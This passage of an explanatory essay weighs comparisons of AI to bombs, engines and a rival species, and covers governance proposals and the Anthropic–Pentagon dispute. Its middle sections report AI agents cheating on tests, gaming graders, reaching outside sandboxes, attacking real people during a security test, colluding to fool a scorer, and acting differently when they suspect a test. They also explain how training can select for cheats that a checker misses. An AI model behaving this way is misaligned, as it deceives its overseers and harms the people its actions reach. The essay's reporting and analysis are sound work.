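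The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had published a similar study in July, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. In the computer security tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The security news site CyberScoop reported that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected training methods were the cause. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of their replies said this was wrong.

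Cheating also seems to be falling. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. We would expect this if engineers were gradually repairing a fault. But even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 8,000 cheats a day if agents did a million jobs a day like Gray Swan's.

User reports suggest that agents often go wrong by trying too hard. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4 per cent as overeagerness and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, and rated 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and almost as many fell into a vague "other" category as into overeagerness. But an overeager agent is still working on its user's task, which is some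 evidence against it pursuing a separate aim.

### Reaching outside the sandbox

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models respect these limits. Anthropic gives the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where reaching something outside would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

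In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, which also reports these figures.

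O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that models reached outside the sandbox up to 96 per cent less often after simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Explaining the rules would do little to stop someone intent on breaking them, so the behaviour looks more like that of an employee who wasn't sure what was allowed. But a system with aims of its own might also follow the rules on a routine task if breaking them didn't serve those aims.

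### Attacks on real people and companies

In a test at AISI, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

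AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

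A misunderstanding would explain why a model attacked people it took to be simulated, but not why it attacked when it could identify them as real. People also make bad excuses for what they want to do. Still, nobody has shown that the model had any aim beyond finding the piece of data AISI had asked for.

Four other incidents look much more like ordinary accidents. Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, which found none as serious. That number makes the incidents look rarer than they were, because the model probably had no opportunity to do the same in most of those transcripts. An earlier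 search had found three of the four incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have got online.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to explain as a mistake. During a security test, they left their sandbox and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent a repeat.

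A thousand agents worked together to get round their limits, trying to score better on a hacking task that people had given them. This resembles what people fear from a rival species, and "tool" no longer describes such systems well, since they choose their own means and persist when something gets in the way. The evidence that they have lasting aims of their own is much weaker.

### How rewarding scores could create an aim

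An aim like that could develop during training, without anything resembling hunger or ambition. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned about this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Forbes Australia reported it, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Christiano said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

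In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model scores well by cheating, training strengthens whatever in the model produced the cheating, just as it would for honest work.

Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 89 per cent of the time, cheats obviously 10 per cent of the time and cheats in a hidden way 1 per cent of the time. Honest attempts earn the reward 60 per cent of the time. The checker catches 80 per cent of obvious cheats and 10 per cent of hidden ones, and the rest earn the reward. Each round of training makes each kind of attempt more or less common, in proportion to how often it earns the reward.

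| Rounds of training | Obvious cheats | Hidden cheats | Cheats that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of attempts | 1% of attempts | 8.1% of attempts |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 39.3% | 3.9% |

After five rounds, the checker catches a tenth as much cheating as at the start, and the developer might well think the problem is nearly solved. After ten rounds, it still catches less than half as much as at the start, although the model now cheats more than three times as often. The hidden cheats would also have disappeared if the checker had caught more than 40 per cent of them. So a fall in detected cheating can mean either that training has worked or that it has selected for cheats that are harder to detect.

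The danger is that one general habit, such as working out what the checker looks at and satisfying that, pays off in thousands of different tasks. Training would then strengthen that habit, and the model would apply it in situations not covered in training. This would be closer to an aim than a separate trick for each task, which would only be a nuisance. For a very capable system with such a habit, the surest way to a high score might be to control the checker, or the people who run it.

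Gray Swan's and AISI's results show that today's models have learned to game scores. No test has shown a model trying to take control of a company or country to improve its score, so Christiano's three-year figure is an expert's judgment about where gaming scores could lead. It depends on how capable models become as well as on how they cheat.

### Cheating that spreads

If cheating is a general habit, it should carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Some first saw a teammate's cheat that had passed as acceptable, while others saw an empty record. All then got a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared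 with 32 per cent of the others.

Correction often failed to stop the cheating. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In another experiment, 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

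The species comparison predicts this kind of persistence, but it could also come from the way language models tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them. An example of cheating may encourage more cheating even when it is labelled "rejected". Vaid's agents were copying one another, which they could do without protecting an aim. The new problem also came soon after the old one, so the result doesn't show a permanent change in the model.

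Changes made in training last longer. According to Faisal, research Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This is harder to explain as copying, and it suggests that cheating in training is worth fixing even when the cheats are harmless.

### Models that suspect a test

Falling rates of misbehaviour are reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A language model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to, unlike the Volkswagen cars that were programmed to detect emissions tests.

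A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Many tests are artificial, and even a perfectly honest model might notice that. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, but asks it to behave consistently whether or not it is being tested.

Anthropic also has a stricter measure, which uses tools for reading a model's internal activity. It counts the transcripts in which treating the situation as a test seems to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

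Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and cheats at a fixed rate when it doesn't. If the rate of suspicion rose from 32 per cent in Opus 5 to 36 per cent in Opus 5.5, that alone would have cut the cheating rate Gray Swan measured from 14.1 to about 13.3 per cent. The actual rate for Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent, so most of the improvement would have to come from something else, such as better training.

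Under the same assumption, the result for Mythos 5.2 is much more worrying. It misused things from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. If it suspected a test in 43 per cent of them, its misuse rate when it suspected nothing would be about 5 per cent. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, that rate would be about 78 per cent. The 43 and 96 per cent figures come from different tests, so neither calculation is an estimate of what Mythos 5.2 really does. But until somebody measures how suspicion affects its behaviour, the sandbox result is consistent with both a low and a very high rate of misuse when it suspects nothing.

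Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had reasoned that they were simulated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may do things in a test that it wouldn't do elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, given how poor Mythos 5's reasons were for thinking the people were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

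### Learning from a first accident

Learning from failures, as engineers did with pressure vessels, works only if people survive the failure, can see what went wrong and can make a repair that lasts. Some people who compare AI to a rival species argue that a system that resists correction would remove all three conditions.

The argument starts from a system that has an aim its developers would remove if they knew of it. If the system can work this out, it has a reason to behave well for as long as they can change it or switch it off. Its good behavior would make people less cautious, and they would find out about the aim only when the system was too powerful to correct.

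An AI system that resists correction poses a different danger from an invention too destructive to survive. A bomb can destroy a city the first time anyone uses it, but smaller tests give an accurate idea of its power. Smaller tests of a system that resists correction could be misleading, and they might become more so as the system becomes more capable.

The argument's weak point is that the system has to hide its aim well from the beginning. If it tried to evade correction before it had the skill to do so, it would give itself away and warn developers. So far, AI systems have often given themselves away. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by evaluators before the attacks of July 2026, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But none of the agents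 effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs. The evaluators thought the agents were far from able to resist a determined effort to shut them down.

People have also learned from the accidents of 2026. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its security tests. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

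The decision resembles a carmaker holding back a car that failed its crash tests. But OpenAI presumably didn't set out to build a more deceptive model, so its training had produced something that it neither wanted nor expected. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that came out in November, had the lowest cheating rate of any model that Gray Swan tested, but outsiders can't tell how far it has really improved and how far it has become better at recognising tests. Gray Swan keeps its test material private, which makes real improvement more likely, though a model could still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

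The warnings may become harder to see. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Invalid excuses in a model's reasoning, like those of Mythos 5, can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

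Whether people get enough warning depends partly on how quickly models learn to hide misbehaviour. If models improve slowly, there should be a long period in which they try to evade correction and fail, and developers can study the failures. If AI research speeds up greatly, that period could be short. Developers can also waste it by responding to each incident with training that continues only until the visible misbehaviour stops, which may leave hidden cheats, as in the example of the checker. It would be safer to find out what in the training rewarded the behaviour, and to keep some tests out of training altogether to check whether the change worked.

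## What policies does each comparison support?

Developers can improve their own training and tests, but they can't make their competitors do the same. Many proposals for AI therefore involve governments, and supporters often point to what governments did about nuclear weapons or cars. Even a good comparison can lead to bad policy, because a rule that worked for an earlier technology may have depended on something AI lacks.

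### The offer to give up the bomb

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government asked a committee how the world could control them. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the work. Oppenheimer wrote most of the report. As Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the report proposed an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, supervise all nuclear research and production, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully.

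The authority's ownership of mines and plants would have made cheating easy to recognise. Any mine or plant run by someone else would have been a violation, whatever its owner said about it, so inspectors would not have had to work out what each one was for. The authority would also have done its own advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind might not have recognised a new threat.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would start dismantling its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union proposed disarming first and setting up controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union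 would build a bomb in secret, which it was already trying to do. The Soviets would have had to let in foreign inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs.

According to Summerscales, Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the original report, so Baruch's changes may have contributed to the plan's failure. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure "overdetermined", because the two countries already distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Their explanation seems more convincing, since the Soviet Union had sped up its own bomb project after Hiroshima and had little reason to stop while it was behind.

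Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, formally offered in the Baruch Plan to give it up, on conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when people see a technology as a threat to their existence, though some of the support may be cynical. In 1946 people had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities at the end of a terrible war. AI has done nothing comparable, and its dangers are harder to picture.

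AI would also be harder to hand over to an international authority, because private companies in several countries are building it and many businesses already depend on it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference that could make limits hard to agree on. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, additional ones are much less useful, so it can accept a limit on their number, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a government.

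### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Hassabis and Altman have suggested as a model, is much weaker than the body Oppenheimer wanted. It dates from 1957 and grew out of an American offer to share nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons. By then uranium had proved too common for anyone to own all of it. The agency's inspectors instead measure nuclear material and compare the amounts with each country's records. They worry about the loss of as little as eight kilograms of plutonium, which could be enough for a bomb.

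A similar agency for AI could keep a register of advanced chips, visit data centres and check that nobody was training a model above an agreed size. It could offer chips to countries that accepted inspections, as the atomic agency offered help with reactors. But inspectors would struggle to tell what the chips were being used for, because the same chips can run a model for customers during the day and train a new one at night. Centrifuges also have both peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. For AI, the nearest equivalent is testing the model, but the results may be unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

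The atomic agency also mostly inspects countries that don't have the bomb. The five states that had tested one before 1967 were allowed to keep their weapons under the 1968 treaty, and they decide which of their sites inspectors can visit. An AI agency that worked this way would mostly inspect countries other than the United States and China, whose companies are the most likely to build a dangerous system.

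The agency's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and India made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Inspections are part of the reason, as are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

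Horowitz and Kahn describe the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, and they doubt that one would work for chips. They think restricting chip exports can still give governments time, but governments would still have to decide how to use it. They could, for example, prepare for attacks that the next generation of AI might make possible.

Arms control between the superpowers may be a better model than inspections of everyone else. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, points to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped some kinds of nuclear missile even though the two sides remained bitter rivals. Each side could check the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing.

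### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) compare AI with the Cold War nuclear standoff, when neither superpower could attack without expecting destruction in return. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals might start by spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and suggests building data centres far from cities in case someone does attack one.

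Critics such as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government needs to know how close the rival is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that it might not find out in time, because counting chips reveals little about improvements in software. METR's study supports this, since even with Anthropic's cooperation the team could only roughly estimate how much faster progress had become. A foreign spy agency would presumably know less, so its government might bomb a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

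Sabotage may also only delay a project. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. A model's weights are easier to replace than a centrifuge, since the owner can keep copies in several places. The threat of sabotage might still discourage a government from openly racing for superintelligence, because a large data centre is expensive and hard to hide. It would be least effective against a small, secret project that relied on better software.

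### Rules for products and uses

People who compare AI with the engine usually want the kind of rules that made cars safer.

| Rule | An example from cars and lorries | What the rule needs | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards | Seat belts in all new American cars from 1968 | Faults that a test can reveal | Models may behave differently in tests |
| Licensing | A test for new British drivers from 1935 | A way to stop people without a licence | Anyone can run a downloaded model in private |
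| Liability | A 1916 New York ruling against Buick, after a wheel collapsed and injured a driver | A traceable cause, and a company able to pay | A catastrophe could cost more than any company owns |
| Rules for particular uses | Limits on American lorry drivers' hours from the 1930s | A regulator who knows the trade | Attackers don't belong to a regulated trade |

Liability gives a company a reason to find dangerous faults before its customers do, without a regulator having to know in advance what those faults are. How well it works depends on the kind of harm. It worked for Buick's wheel because everyone could see which wheel had broken, but it was little use against leaded petrol, whose harm nobody could trace to one company. For the same reason, it should work better for an AI agent that deletes a customer's files than for a chatbot that slightly weakens its users' judgement.

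Horowitz and Kahn prefer to regulate particular uses through existing institutions, which already cover almost everything AI might do, from bank loans to weapons testing. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and the treaty on the law of the sea. A health regulator can assess whether a program detects sepsis without deciding whether AI is intelligent. But copying some of these models would mean strict rules for AI companies. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe.

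The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mostly of this kind. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. It also places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models, because a fault in one could affect every product built on it.

Rules about use would have missed some of the most serious incidents of 2026. Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security test at AISI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during another. No hospital, bank or airline was using those agents at the time. To prevent such attacks, a government would need rules for how companies test their models and use them internally.

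### When rules come late

Most rules for engines came long after the harm began. Well over a million Americans had died on the roads before Congress passed the car safety law of 1966. The delay was a disgrace, but Congress was still able to act, and the new standards prevented a great many deaths.

Late rules are much less useful when the first disaster is too large to recover from, as with an engineered pandemic, or when the people who need protection lose the power to demand it, as with gradual disempowerment. Governments could write some rules in advance that take effect only when a model shows a certain ability in tests. This would avoid restricting models that turn out to be harmless, but it relies on testers finding the ability before an attacker does.

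Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as a way to deal with dangers that nobody can predict well. Because experts disagree so much about AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help no matter which experts turn out to be right, such as protecting people who report problems inside AI companies and strengthening defences outside the models. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a user who is selling shoes from one who is trying to steal a password. An email filter that checks where the message came from and where its links lead has a better chance of catching the thief.

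They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. If everyone depended on two or three models, a single flaw could affect them all, and the companies that own them would have a dangerous amount of power. With many models, defenders would have more tools and no one company would be indispensable.

Resilience works well against frequent attacks of limited size, like most fraud and hacking, but is less convincing as a defense against a single enormous one. Some governments built fallout shelters during the Cold War, but none would have treated them as a substitute for preventing nuclear war. So the case for resilience depends on how much damage one person with a good AI model could do, which nobody yet knows.

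### A halt to building superintelligence

Resilience and rules adopted late wouldn't help much against a superintelligent system that resisted correction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose their aims, and that a superintelligent system would almost certainly have aims incompatible with human survival. On this view, people couldn't learn from a first failure because they wouldn't survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to stop the development of more capable AI worldwide, a narrower policy than Butler's proposal to destroy every machine.

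The halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose would rely on countries agreeing to gather all powerful AI chips in places that international inspectors could monitor. To be safe, they would set the limit for unmonitored chips at around eight of the best ones available in 2024. If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre and ignored warnings, they think the other countries should be willing to destroy the data centre, even at some risk of war. They want a halt because AI could be like a rival species, but they would enforce it with methods from nuclear arms control.

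Better software would gradually undermine such a limit. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, at that rate eight chips could do it in about ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect research.

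Many people reject the halt because they don't accept its premise that extinction is nearly certain. Today's AI systems cheat and sometimes break out of their limits, but no test has shown that they have lasting aims of their own, so near-certainty is hard to justify. A supporter of the halt can reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be a good reason to stop, if stopping worked.

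A halt would have serious drawbacks too. It could delay AI that helps defenders find flaws in software, and treatments for diseases that kill tens of millions of people a year. A halt that only careful countries obeyed might put a less careful one in the lead. The inspectors would also need a great deal of power, which a government could abuse. These drawbacks are much easier to accept if the alternative is extinction than if it is more fraud and some lost jobs, so people disagree about the halt mostly because they disagree about the risk.

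### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a contract dispute forced people to apply these comparisons to an actual decision. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

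Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. The limits existed only in the contract, because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the rules by technical means. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

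On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

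Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

### Thompson's argument and Patel's reply

Three days later the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic should have expected something like this. He took the comparison with nuclear weapons from Amodei, who had used it to argue against selling advanced chips to China. Nuclear weapons limit even the United States, which can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, whoever controls it could rival the American military, and no government would let a private company have such power. In the passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson says the government would be "absolutely incentivized to destroy that company". In his view, unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position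 and left decisions about military use to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Readers disagreed about whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called it a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) reports that Thompson meant to describe how power works rather than endorse what the Pentagon did. But Sharp and Thompson's (2026) summary in *This Week in Stratechery* calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate and its position "intolerable", which goes beyond description.

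The argument is quite strong as a prediction but much weaker as a justification for what the government did in February 2026, because Thompson accepted that current models don't rival the military. Anthropic was refusing to sell Claude for two purposes, not using it to command troops.

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith sides with Thompson and uses the bomb to argue for state control of AI, because a state can't function without a monopoly on force. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Smith also asks why anyone may use an AI agent, which could soon be more dangerous than a gun. He suggests the reason may be the same as for cars, which governments allow because the economy depends on them, even though a driver can kill a crowd of people.

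The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Patel thinks the Pentagon had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, and might have done the same in Hegseth's place, since an army can't let a supplier cut it off during a war. He objects to punishing a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy, than like a single weapon. He argues that Thompson's reasoning would have allowed governments to seize any factory during the industrial revolution and destroy any manufacturer that resisted. Free societies instead restricted particular products of industry, such as chemical weapons, and Patel wants them to ban particular destructive uses of AI in the same way.

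The history of industry supports Patel less than this suggests. In 1942 the American government stopped civilian car production, and the carmakers built tanks and aircraft. The Defense Production Act was written for steel mills and ammunition factories. But when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The comparison with industry therefore supports compelling companies in some emergencies, under laws that courts can enforce, but gives little support to ruining a company for turning down a contract.

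Patel's other reason is that Anthropic has competitors, so the Pentagon could buy a similar model from someone else. Patel agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. So Patel and Thompson disagree mainly about how concentrated AI will become. Thompson's comparison will fit better if AI research starts to accelerate by itself and one company pulls far ahead, while Patel's will fit better if several companies stay close together.

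Competition also means Anthropic's refusal can't prevent mass surveillance for long. Patel estimates that AI could already analyse a frame every ten seconds from all 100 million security cameras in America for about $30 billion a year. If the price keeps falling tenfold each year, the same analysis would cost $300 million two years later, and some other company would be willing to sell it. Patel therefore wants laws against mass surveillance. Thompson would leave such decisions to Congress and the president, so a law passed by Congress could satisfy both.

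The comparison with nuclear weapons has been used to support nearly opposite policies. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the bomb was too dangerous for any one nation to control, while Thompson thinks a nation has to control something so powerful. Amodei used the comparison to ask the government to restrict China, and Thompson used it against Amodei's own company, Anthropic. Anthropic has also suggested that the most advanced AI may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy. Patel fears that a government could use such rules to ban any model that refused to help it spy on citizens, by calling the refusal a dangerous sign of autonomy.

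### What the courts decided

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so two courts took up the matter. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the labels while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the label would interfere with how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war.

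In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the other label and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect. It was also discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work, which would be odd if it really feared sabotage.

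In September, however, the appeals court upheld the label it was reviewing, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, because a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. This worry about an unreliable supplier would also apply to an engine that its manufacturer could switch off remotely, and it doesn't depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon.

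Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

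## Who holds which view, and do the comparisons change minds?

Amodei, Thompson and Patel all think about AI for a living, so their comparisons are a poor guide to what other people believe. Researchers have surveyed the public and AI experts, and run experiments on whether changing the metaphor changes people's opinions. Very little of this work covers comparisons to bombs, engines or rival species, so most of the evidence is indirect.

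### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked about a thousand Americans a month from May 2023 to August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They missed four months for technical reasons and discarded 276 answers that ChatGPT appeared to have written, leaving 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 kinds.

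The most common comparisons were to a tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Assistants, robots and computers came next. About 2 per cent of people compared AI to a growing life form, such as a plant, and another 2 per cent to an animal, including one person who called it "a tame wolf". None of the 20 kinds of comparison was to a weapon. A car engine appears only as an example of a tool, because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it", a reason unrelated to smog or road deaths.

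The survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so it doesn't show that Americans reject the comparison with the bomb. Hardly anyone would use an atomic bomb to explain how a chatbot works. If the survey had asked what could go wrong, more people might have compared AI to weapons and fewer to calculators.

Cheng and colleagues also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period, and the metaphors became warmer. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. Americans were increasingly describing AI as a kind of person, but mostly as a helpful one, which does not suggest fear of a rival species.

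People who used warm metaphors tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. The 57 people who called AI a thief trusted it less. Frequency of AI use, age, sex, race and the date together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. But the study can't show that metaphors cause trust, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. People might call AI a friend because they already trust it.

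The public does have gloomier images of AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that Americans described AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box, whose contents nobody can put back. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each idea.

### Tools and agents among the experts

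For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference. Only 111 replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved. Other experts tended to believe that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes this second outlook as viewing future AI systems more like species than tools.

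| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
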